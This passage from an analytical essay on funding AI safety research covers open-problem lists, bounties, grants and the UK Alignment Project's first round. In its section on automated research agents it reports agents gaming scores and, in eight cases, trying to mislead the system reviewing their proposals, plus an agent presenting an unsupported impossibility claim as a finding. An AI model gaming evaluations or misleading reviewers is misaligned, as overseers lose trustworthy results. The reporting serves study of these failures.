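The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the claim also covers other research agendas, including that of ARC, a non-profit that studies alignment theory, while the admission covers only the institute's own list. But the list is weak support for the claim. Three of its seven theoretical items are requests for a formal definition. One of these is "unexploitable search", a way of choosing among many acceptable answers so that a model cannot pick one that serves a hidden aim. A fourth item contains only one example question, about prover-estimator debate,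 and a promise of more. The most precisely stated problems are two of ARC's conjectures, which the institute added at the end.

Finding the right definition is real theoretical work, and some theorists like it best. But it suits people who already understand what the definition is for, and specialists from other fields usually don't. UK AISI doesn't say how many theorists or problems there are, so nobody can check its estimate directly. If there were 30 theorists, tenfold growth would add 270 more, or nearly 40 for each theoretical item on the list. Even if other agendas tripled the number of items, there would be about 13 newcomers for each. Some items are broad enough to occupy 13 people, but mostly because nobody has yet divided them into separate problems.

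The institute did some of that dividing itself. After the list, it published posts on particular problems, and by August 2025 the Alignment Project's agenda listed subproblems and suggested reading in a set format. So the tenfold figure is plausible as an estimate of how much theory remains to be done, but it was almost certainly too high as a count of problems a newcomer could have started on in May 2025.

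The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding, may provide a better test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 for September 2027. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that it has an initial $10 million and is also recruiting theorists from computer science and physics. If the recruits quickly find enough work on problems that others have already written down, UK AISI was right. If they instead spend their first year working out what the problems are, the field was short of problem statements as well as theorists.

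### How lists fail

A list of open problems can lead to new research quickly. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* credits a list on emergent misalignment with prompting "a stream of exciting work". Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly much more widely. It probably helped that researchers had a striking experiment to start from and could vary it with few resources.

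When an item is too broad, the failure can be hard to spot because the item may still attract plenty of work. In its item on debate effectiveness, UK AISI asks researchers to verify that debate "actually works", which could describe almost any experiment on debate. Researchers can then propose whatever they were already planning, leaving the organisation with results it cannot compare or use. To test an item before publishing it, the organisation could ask three researchers what they would hand in at the end. If their answers are very different, the item needs narrowing.

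Items that are too hard tend to get no responses. This also happens when the right people never see the list, so the organisation has to ask some of them why they didn't take up the item. A general guarantee against exploration hacking is probably too hard at present. Alongside it, UK AISI offers the smaller task of training models to exploration hack on purpose and looking for ways to stop them. For tamper resistance, Thinking Machines instead welcomes negative and impossibility results, so a researcher who shows that a safeguard cannot work has still answered the question.

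Some listed problems have already been solved by the time anyone reads them. The organisation may learn this when an applicant cites the solution, or only after it has paid for the same result again. Restating problems for other fields makes this more likely, because the solution may exist under a name that no alignment researcher would search for. The Alignment Project's format helps a little by putting established subproblems, with citations, under one heading and questions "where we are not aware of prior work" under another, so a specialist who knows of such work has reason to send a correction.

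That only works if someone answers. When nobody does, many proposals repeat the same misunderstanding. Researchers with friends at the organisation can ask privately, but the newcomers it most wants to reach cannot. The Alignment Project did fairly well on this in 2025, with a webinar and an email address, and UK AISI planned to add to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* as queries came in. But the project stopped taking questions on 13 August, two weeks after the launch and four weeks before the deadline, which was too late for anyone who first read the list after a summer holiday. The fund can also provide an expert to discuss ideas with throughout a project, but only to grant winners.

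Neglect is the easiest failure to see from outside. UK AISI promised to keep its May 2025 list up to date. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released their paper on prover-estimator debate later that year, but the list still describes the proof as unpublished. Similarly, one page of the Alignment Project's website says to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

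Publishing a list in dated editions at least lets readers see how old it is. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reissued an international list of research priorities in July as *Singapore Consensus 2026*, two months after contributors met. A list drawn from a safety case should also change whenever the case does. The developer can easily find the affected questions if each one is listed with its claim from the case.

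## Deciding whether to send a problem out and how to pay for it

An organisation's own staff might solve a problem sooner than outsiders would, and AI agents can now do some kinds of research for a few dollars an hour. The organisation should consider both options before it publishes the problem or decides how to pay an outsider.

Staff are the obvious choice when the work depends on material the organisation will not share, such as model weights or incident records. They also have to handle gaps that depend on how the organisation runs its systems, such as whether errors are independent in the debate sketch. For most other gaps, the organisation chooses between outsiders and AI agents. Two studies from summer 2026 give very different impressions of what agents can do.

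### Problems that come with a score

The best evidence for using agents comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then looked at all the agents' scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

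Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical result. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

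For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Excluding GPU costs, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

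The comparison favours the agents in two ways. First, they could revise a method after seeing its score, and the researchers could not. Anthropic therefore views the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Second, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If every method were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 scores would overstate the true value by about 8 points. The best of four scores, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would overstate it by about 3.

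The most striking figures are for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. These figures need care because the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, whereas the 85% comes from the best methods the agents found. Anthropic says the agents beat the best human proposal by only 20%, which implies that one researcher closed about two-thirds of the gap at the first attempt.

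Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance. If a problem already has good benchmarks, there may be little point in paying outsiders to suggest solutions.

Somebody still has to build the benchmarks. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, and some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody also has to watch the agents. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals.

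### Problems without one

Much safety research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question, about the personas that language models adopt, came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, so it probably resembles the problems the institute might want to outsource.

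The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering with almost no help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPUs that kept crashing. Their judgement was much worse. They gave up their most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, and never went back to look for a new approach. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

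One agent was supposed to design a detector for changes in the data a model receives. After several failed attempts, it argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". In a safety case, that claim would be an unsupported inference presented as a finding. The author noticed it because he had spent months on the same question. An organisation that outsources a problem because it lacks the expertise has no such reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues worry that research could look compelling while nobody spots a critical error, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

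The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Since both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, their results probably differ more because of the tasks than the model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

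For now, agents are a good choice for problems with a trusted score, so an organisation should mainly ask outsiders for help with problems that lack one. For example, an organisation with good benchmarks for sycophancy has little reason to buy ideas for reducing it, but may badly need a benchmark for something nobody has measured. Outsiders can use agents too, so a psychologist who understands how judges go wrong but has never trained a model may now need much less engineering help.

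### Paying for effort or for results

Economists distinguish "push" funding, which pays for research inputs, from "pull" funding, which pays for success. Grants and fellowships are push funding, and bounties and prizes are pull funding. There is little evidence about when prizes work, so most of the advice rests on theory. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes* that evaluating a prize means estimating what would have happened without it, and that only a few studies have made progress on this.

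*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983), an early formal treatment, compares patents, prizes and contracts based on what researchers and the sponsor each know. If both know what an invention will cost and what it is worth, prizes and contracts are better than patents. If only the researchers know, patents may be better, because inventors risk their own money on the projects they believe in. But hardly anyone can make money by patenting a way to close a gap in a safety case, so a safety funder has to decide for itself what an answer is worth, even though researchers usually know more about their chances of finding one.

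*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) advises funders to start by asking whether they can describe the work, define success and identify the best people. For a gap in a safety case, the choice between push funding, such as grants, and pull funding, such as bounties, depends mostly on whether the funder can specify the result beforehand and check it cheaply, and on who bears the cost of failure.

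### Specifying the result

In an example from Clancy and colleagues, "work to improve pandemic preparedness" is clear enough for a grant, but a prize might need a target such as a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. If the target is vague, the sponsor can save money by claiming that a good result fell short. Researchers who expect this will put in less effort, which economists call the hold-up problem.

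A precise target achieves little if the underlying science is missing. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to use growing volumes of biofuel. They met the targets for corn ethanol, which had a mature production process, but fell far short on ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants, which still needed scientific advances. A large bounty for a general guarantee against exploration hacking would probably fail for the same reason.

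In a 2023 report on applying bounties to AI, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed larger prizes for more precisely defined targets. For example, an independent evaluator could define a dangerous capability and offer up to $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate it in a public model. Rethink Priorities suggested a maximum of $10,000 for a contest in which a panel judges entries against broad criteria. A sponsor that offered large rewards on loose terms could owe far more than it had planned.

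A sponsor that cannot define success may still be able to tell which of two answers is better. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses research tournaments, in which the best entry wins a fixed sum. They suit problems where the sponsor cannot observe effort and no court could verify the result. Because the sponsor has to pay someone the prize, it also gains nothing by understating the quality of the entries. However, the best entry may still not be good enough for a safety case. Taylor also found that each contestant works less hard as the number of contestants grows, so a sponsor should limit entry.

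### Checking the entries

*Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) points out that a sponsor who pays prizes according to value has to assess every invention submitted. This can be expensive. According to Rethink Priorities, cybersecurity bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. At that rate, a $25,000 bounty would attract about 500 people. If each sent in one entry and an expert spent half an hour on it at $150 an hour, the judging would cost $37,500, more than the bounty.

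Staff can confirm that a safeguard is broken by repeating the attack, but checking an argument takes much longer. AI reviewers might eventually make this faster, but the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is ambiguous. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. That was correct because both papers were poor, but it means nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

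With a grant, the funder does much of the judging at the start, when comparing proposals. Because the money does not depend on success, researchers might be tempted to "take the money and run", as Gallini and Scotchmer put it. The prospect of future grants usually prevents this, because funders consider what applicants achieved with earlier ones. That incentive is weaker if the fund may not run again, or for specialists from other fields who may never want a second AI safety grant.

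Paying in stages is one solution. After withdrawing a contract with Kistler Aerospace to supply the International Space Station, NASA switched to fixed payments for completing set development milestones. Clancy and colleagues credit the change with enabling new companies such as SpaceX to develop their capabilities. Milestones require the funder to know roughly what the stages will be, which is realistic for an experiment on human judges but much less so for a search for the right definition.

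### Who bears the cost of failure

With a bounty, the researcher bears the cost of a failed attempt. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A researcher is considering a $25,000 bounty that would take 80 hours of work, with a 5% chance of winning:

0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250

$1,250 ÷ 80 hours ≈ $16 an hour

The researcher will probably earn nothing, a risk that the average doesn't show. Someone would have to attempt 14 such bounties, which would take 28 weeks of full-time work, to have a better than even chance of winning at least one. Average pay would match the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers if the chance of winning were 48% or the bounty were $240,000.

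These terms can still attract people who already have a salary or who hope a good entry will lead to a job, and especially anyone who already has most of the answer. For a researcher with a 50% chance of winning, the same bounty is worth $156 an hour. The best argument for bounties is that the sponsor does not need to know who has a promising idea, because researchers know whether they have one, and those without one have good reason not to enter.

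But the terms exclude people who depend on research for their income, and anyone who would first have to pay for computing or study participants. They also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A complexity theorist who has never worked on AI safety would need extra time to learn the background and would probably have a lower chance of winning, yet UK AISI restated its problems for these very specialists. Agents, on the other hand, might do well. At $4 an hour, 80 hours of an agent's work costs $320 before GPUs, so even a 5% chance of winning would make an attempt worthwhile. Sponsors should expect many entries from agents wherever the check is automatic.

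Bounties also lose information about failed attempts. If 20 capable people try to break a safeguard and cannot, that is useful evidence for a safety case, but only if someone recorded what they tried. People who don't win a bounty have little reason to write up their attempts, but a funder can make a report a condition of a grant.

Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that the best arrangement generally combines fixed payments with prizes. In the illustration, the sponsor could instead pay five researchers $3,000 each and offer a further $10,000 for success, keeping the maximum cost at $25,000. Each researcher would be paid even if they failed, and if each still had a 5% chance of winning, their expected pay would be about $44 an hour. But the sponsor would lose $15,000 if everyone failed, and it would have to pick the right five people.

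A sponsor can also hold back part of the payment until the result proves useful. This may be worthwhile because prizes have typically produced demonstrations rather than innovations ready for widespread use, as Kremer and Williams (2010) note in *Incentivizing Innovation*. In 1992, a group of electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator but tied most of the money to sales. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications but never received the prize because it sold too few refrigerators.

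The equivalent for a safety case would be to make the last payment when a developer relies on the result. That would be hard on the researcher, who can't control whether the developer abandons the whole approach. It would be fairer to make the last payment depend on a test on a larger model.

The table applies this reasoning to the four kinds of gap in a safety case.

| Gap | Instrument | Reason |
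|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A challenge grant with milestones, or agents if a trusted score already exists | The funder can describe the study in advance, and the researcher has costs to meet before there is any result. An unwelcome measurement is as useful as a welcome one, so payment should not depend on the answer. |
| Unproved theorem | A grant or fellowship while the definitions are unsettled, then a bounty for a proof or a counterexample | Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, but only once the statement is exact. Until then, theorists need an income. |
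| Unsupported inference | A fellowship | Nobody can specify a good answer beforehand, so the researcher needs regular contact with someone who knows the safety case. Agents' poor judgement is a serious weakness here. |
| Unanswered defeater | A bounty to find out whether the objection is right, and a grant to answer it | One demonstrated flaw can prove the objection right, and staff can check it cheaply. An unclaimed bounty does not prove it wrong, so answering it takes planned research. Neither helps where no evidence could settle the matter. |

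## Running a grant round

The Alignment Project's first round is a good example of how a grant round works because UK AISI published its rules, timetable and results. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Governments, companies and philanthropists supplied the money. With grants of £50,000 to £1 million, the opening sum could have paid for 15 to 300 projects.

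### A short first application

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September, to submit an expression of interest. UK AISI allowed 500 words for the problem statement, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. It suggested that the problem statement cover the problem, its relevance to the fund's research priorities, the proposed solution and what was new about it. Applicants also had to pick the priority area that best fitted their proposal. The form had no question about which claim in a safety case the work would support, so applicants who knew had to explain this within the existing word limits.

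A short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose an expression of interest takes two days to write and a full proposal takes ten. If about 800 people wrote expressions of interest and only the 101 shortlisted by the institute wrote full proposals, they would have spent about 2,600 working days in total, or 44 per award. If all 800 had written full proposals instead, they would have spent 133 days per award.

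UK AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. "Actionability" means that the research should have tangible outputs and some way for other people to use them. Officially, a proposal had to pass on all five criteria, so an excellent plan could not make up for a lack of originality. At its webinar for applicants, however, UK AISI said it would evaluate the first applications "holistically".

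The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them (less than 13%) and funded 60 of those (59%). The overall success rate was below 7.5%.

About 700 of the 740 or more unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the first stage, based on a few pages, and received no individual feedback. They could apply again in a later round, but not with an identical proposal, so they had to revise it without knowing what was wrong. This matters most for the specialists from other fields whom the institute wanted to attract, such as complexity theorists, because they would not find out if they had misread the problem.

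The timetable allowed one week for this first review. Reading 800 applications once, at 20 minutes each, would take 267 hours, a full week's work for seven people. The institute had no earlier round to help it predict how many would arrive. A funder planning a first call should probably assume it will get more applications than it can read carefully.

### Four weeks with a research sponsor

The institute assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, a member of its staff who helped turn the expression of interest into a full proposal. The guidance allowed four weeks for this. Sponsors could clarify the scope and objectives, comment on the method and its risks, and adjust the budget to the research. If the proposal succeeded, the applicant and sponsor would typically speak once a month.

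These four weeks are the most useful part of the process for matching researchers to gaps, because they are the first time someone who knows why the institute wants an answer talks to someone who might supply it. For example, the psychologist who wanted to study group size could learn that the institute was worried about time pressure before spending anything. The sponsor can clarify the problem for one proposal at this stage, though a better problem statement would have clarified it for all of them.

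It also takes a lot of staff time. If sponsors spent three hours a week on each of the 101 proposals, the four weeks would take about 1,200 hours, or eight people working full time. Sponsors would have to understand both the safety case and the applicant's field, and few people do. A sponsor from the institute will know the institute's own safety case sketches much better than an AI company's unpublished case, so the advice may be weakest where the gap is in the company's argument.

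A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal tends to want it to succeed. To avoid this "advocacy bias", the institute kept sponsors off the final assessment panel. Each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, and a selection board made the final decisions.

This protects only the final stage. According to the same rules, sponsors reviewed the quality of the first applications, after checks on eligibility and conflicts of interest. So the independent panel chose among 101 proposals that sponsors had already picked from 800. Sponsors are better placed than outsiders to recognise a proposal that addresses a real gap, but they are also likely to favour approaches they already believe in. If they had wrongly dismissed an idea in September, the panel would never have seen it. A funder could check for this with little extra work by sending the panel a small random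 sample of rejected applications.

### When the money arrived

The institute planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, 98 to 112 days after the launch. The first awards became public on 19 February 2026, 204 days after the launch, when Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its researchers had won funding. Winners may have heard privately before then, so they did not necessarily wait the full three months after the last planned date.

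A shortage of money seems to have been part of the problem. On 27 November, eight days after decisions were due, Irving (2025) appealed for more funders. He wrote that about 100 applications were "very promising" and that the fund was £13–17 million short. By February the coalition had raised another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not influence the selection.

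£27 million divided among 60 projects is £450,000 each. The true average could be lower, because the February announcement described the £27 million as "available". However, UK AISI later wrote that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

It is hard to tell how many good proposals missed out for lack of money. Irving's figures imply roughly £28–32 million for about 100 projects, an average of around £300,000. At that average, £27 million should have covered about 90. Perhaps the winning projects were larger than average, or their budgets grew while sponsors worked on them. Irving may also have allowed for some rejections by the panel, in which case the £12 million nearly filled the gap and most of the 41 unsuccessful finalists were rejected on merit.

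The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, which is less time than it took to select them. For the fund as a whole it recommended 6 to 24 months, so a project that started on the day of the announcement would finish between August 2026 and February 2028, 13 to 31 months after the call. A theorem about debate would probably still be useful by then, but a measurement of how much a particular model helps cyberattackers might be about a model that nobody uses anymore.

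### Novelty and plain work

Innovation fits safety cases least well of the five criteria. Under the guidance, proposals should "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", but many gaps need incremental work. For example, the study of human judges might need 4,700 rulings for each way of judging, and collecting them is mostly repetition. Reviewers who applied the rule strictly would have to reject that study, even if the safety case badly needed the result.

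Applicants can anticipate this and make their proposals look more original. Suppose the psychologist can collect 9,400 rulings, enough to compare two established ways of judging, but adds a new method of her own to satisfy the reviewers. Each method now gets about 3,100 rulings. If one of the established methods really halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference drops from 80% to about 63%, so the study is less likely to close the gap.

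We have no direct evidence that this happened in the first round, because the institute did not publish the proposals it rejected. It chose three winners to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and all three are new approaches. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible in the part that checks hypotheses. A group of economists is applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Two Stanford researchers are working on a more predictable way to train models. But funders tend to advertise their most striking projects, and the other 57 may include plainer ones.

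The rules leave some room for work that uses existing methods, because the relevance criterion counts "filling gaps in existing knowledge" in a proposal's favour. It would be better if the innovation criterion did too. Reviewers could ask whether anyone already knows the answer, rather than whether anyone has used the method before. A replication on a new type of model or a much larger version of an old experiment would pass that test. For a gap that a safety case clearly identifies, a funder could drop the innovation requirement.

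### Payment after the work

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. Paying in arrears limits what the funder can lose on a project that makes no progress, but somebody else has to cover the costs until the payment arrives.

A host organisation that spends an average grant of £450,000 evenly over a year spends £37,500 in the first month and reports at the end of it. If the money takes another month to arrive, the host will have spent £75,000 before it receives anything. A university can usually cover that, but a non-profit with three employees might not be able to, even though it may be the better team. Independent researchers do not face the problem directly, because the institute usually pairs them with an organisation that administers the grant.

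Milestones need particular care in theoretical work. If an agreement promises a proof by month six, a researcher who finds a counterexample in month four has answered the question but missed the milestone. When a project cannot be completed, the AI Security Institute's rules allow funders to end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there are valid reasons. A milestone such as "a proof, a counterexample or a report on why both attempts failed" would cover each of these outcomes. Applicants should settle the wording with their sponsor early, because the institute's *How to apply* describes the agreement for government-funded projects as standard and not open to negotiation, and gives winners one week to sign it.

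Some other terms also favour established teams. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host for the whole grant, which excludes most PhD students. If the lead applicant moves to another university, the agreement ends. The fund covers salaries but not training, since it expects teams to have the skills already. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of attracting people who have never considered alignment. A cognitive scientist who needs a month to learn how debate works would have to count that time as part of the research or learn from the sponsor.

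### The second round

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards and said that a second round would open in summer 2026. The notices on the Alignment Project's website conflict because the plan later changed. In March, UK AISI still expected to reopen applications. By August, it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

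The later notice gives no reason. One possible reason is that the institute lost many of the people who had run the first round. During 2026, Irving, Jacob Pfau and other members of its alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit that researches alignment theory and how to automate it. Another founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. But this evidence is circumstantial. Resolution does not connect its founding with the second round, and the institute may have had different reasons, such as its partners' budgets.

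In mid-October 2026, the AI Security Institute's front page featured no new grant call. This is only weak evidence against a second round, since a smaller call might not appear there.

Cancelling a round harms more than the projects it would have funded. The institute had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals for future rounds, and those who did so now have nowhere to submit them. Cancellation also weakens the incentive that the prospect of another grant gives current grant-holders. Payment in arrears partly makes up for this, but it only ensures that researchers deliver what they promised, and safety cases sometimes need them to do more.

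Resolution's founders now favour bringing researchers together instead, arguing that science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will do so very few times before it arrives. The Alignment Project took more than six months to get from its call to its awards, so this objection applies fairly strongly to grant rounds.

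The argument is weaker for problems that researchers can work on separately, which is how the institute described most of its questions. Someone working on a proof about stable arguments does not need to talk every day with an expert on exploration. A single organisation will also probably try fewer approaches than 60 teams chosen from 466 institutions, even if it gives its research directors a lot of freedom. The founders do see value in outside groups. They plan to make the case for smaller organisations to funders, and may eventually regrant some money themselves.

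Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's entire first round.

### Other grant programmes

The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, has a minimum grant of £50,000. It also assigns sponsors, and it asks for research that would not happen without the funding. This is a better test than novelty for gaps that only need a large, tedious measurement, because nobody else will pay for that work.

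The AI Security Institute's grant terms varied between web pages. *Grants* says that the whole process takes eight to ten weeks and that the institute pays monthly. *AISI Challenge Fund*, on the government's grants website, allows up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the final decision, and says the institute normally pays only after approving the final report. On those terms, a team with the maximum grant of £200,000 would have to finance the entire project until then. Applicants would have been wise to plan for the longer timetable and later payment. A procurement notice from the AI Security Institute (2025) has an eight-month gap between its closing date of 1 August 2025 and the contract start date of 1 April 2026.

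The Systemic Safety Grants were the institute's first scheme. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, they supported research on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related failures, and the six-week call closed on 26 November 2024. Few of the projects bear directly on a developer's safety case. One exception might be a study of AI in high-hazard environments that involves the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The study could bring in people who know how older industries argue that their operations are safe.

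The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* explains that more than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and the institute made the final choice. The Alignment Project, by contrast, left shortlisting to its sponsors. Using external reviewers reduces the risk that staff will reject unfamiliar ideas, but the reviewers are less likely than staff to know which gap matters.

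AI companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and it has over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. The fund had issued separate calls on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Some of the winners are doing the basic work that safety cases need. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The institute's research agenda includes a closely related gap.

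| | Applications | Shortlisted | Awards | Success rate | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Under 7% | Up to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Under 7.5% | About £450,000 on average |
| AI Safety Fund, 11-project cohort | Over 100 | Unknown | 11 | Under 11% | About $450,000 on average |

The Meridian Institute, which administered the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over the fund. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That is close to what a developer with a gap in its safety case would want, though there cannot be much money left. The companies have also moved towards funds that others run. OpenAI ran its own Superalignment grants in 2023–24 but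 paid into the Alignment Project in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, published its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 research areas. A star marks the topics the funder most wants to support, and a dagger marks those where it will set a high bar. These marks take almost no effort to add, and they show applicants how much the funder wants each answer, which most lists leave out. An organisation with a safety case could use the same marks to show how much of the argument depends on each gap.

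Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Credits are quick to use and suit a researcher who already has a salary and needs only computing power. They would not pay for judges in a study of human error or for a theorist's time.

### What grantmakers are short of

For several years, AI safety funders have had trouble finding both people to assess proposals and proposals worth funding. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending. When he and his team looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

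The first shortage has become more serious as budgets have grown. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people do this work. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for $17–33 million a year on average. If grants averaged about $600,000, as the Alignment Project's do, each person would make roughly 28 to 55 awards a year. If 7.5% of applicants succeeded, each would have about 370 to 740 applications to read.

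A grantmaker with too much money and too little time is likely to make fewer, larger grants to organisations that can decide how to spend them, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. This is reasonable, but it puts small, specific gaps at a disadvantage because they take almost as much effort to assess as large programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach researchers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has some reason to see the problem from a grantmaker's side.

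Hazell points out that grantmakers also create opportunities, for example by recruiting founders for projects that don't exist yet. For some gaps, this might work better than an open call. If only a dozen people could make progress on exploration guarantees, a grantmaker could phone all of them in a week, and the institute would not have to read 800 applications hoping one of the dozen had applied.

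Experienced researchers are scarce too. Resolution's founders consider this shortage one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and they concede that their own hiring may make it worse. They do not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so someone else will have to train the researchers who could apply to the next call for proposals.

The money is not entirely secure either. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by the time Austin Chen published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), a set of questions he had written for a strategy summit. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80%, within two years. A commenter on his draft passed on Claude's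 estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the main philanthropic funders are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit most of them at once.

Another comment on the draft suggests that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be true of research on future systems, but it is less convincing for safety cases, since companies would still be running their existing models. Losing the funding would also hurt a researcher halfway through a two-year grant paid in arrears. Government money has its own risks, as the missing second round shows, but it is less likely to disappear at the same time as other funders' money.

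Grantmakers can save time by reusing each other's reviews. The Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful finalists had each been through a first review, several weeks with a sponsor, and a panel review. With the applicants' permission, the institute could share their proposals and the panel's comments with other funders. Those funders would have to check whether each proposal had failed on merit or for lack of money, but that takes much less time than running another round.

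## Using fellowships to get specific work done

Unlike in a grant round, where applicants propose the work, the mentor in a fellowship usually brings the problem. Anthropic says its mentors "pitch" project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. So someone who knows why the company wants an answer is involved from the start.

The mentor also stays involved. Anthropic promised weekly research meetings when it launched its programme, whereas a grant-holder on the Alignment Project typically speaks to a research sponsor once a month. A fellow might therefore lose a week to a misunderstanding that would take a grant-holder a month to discover.

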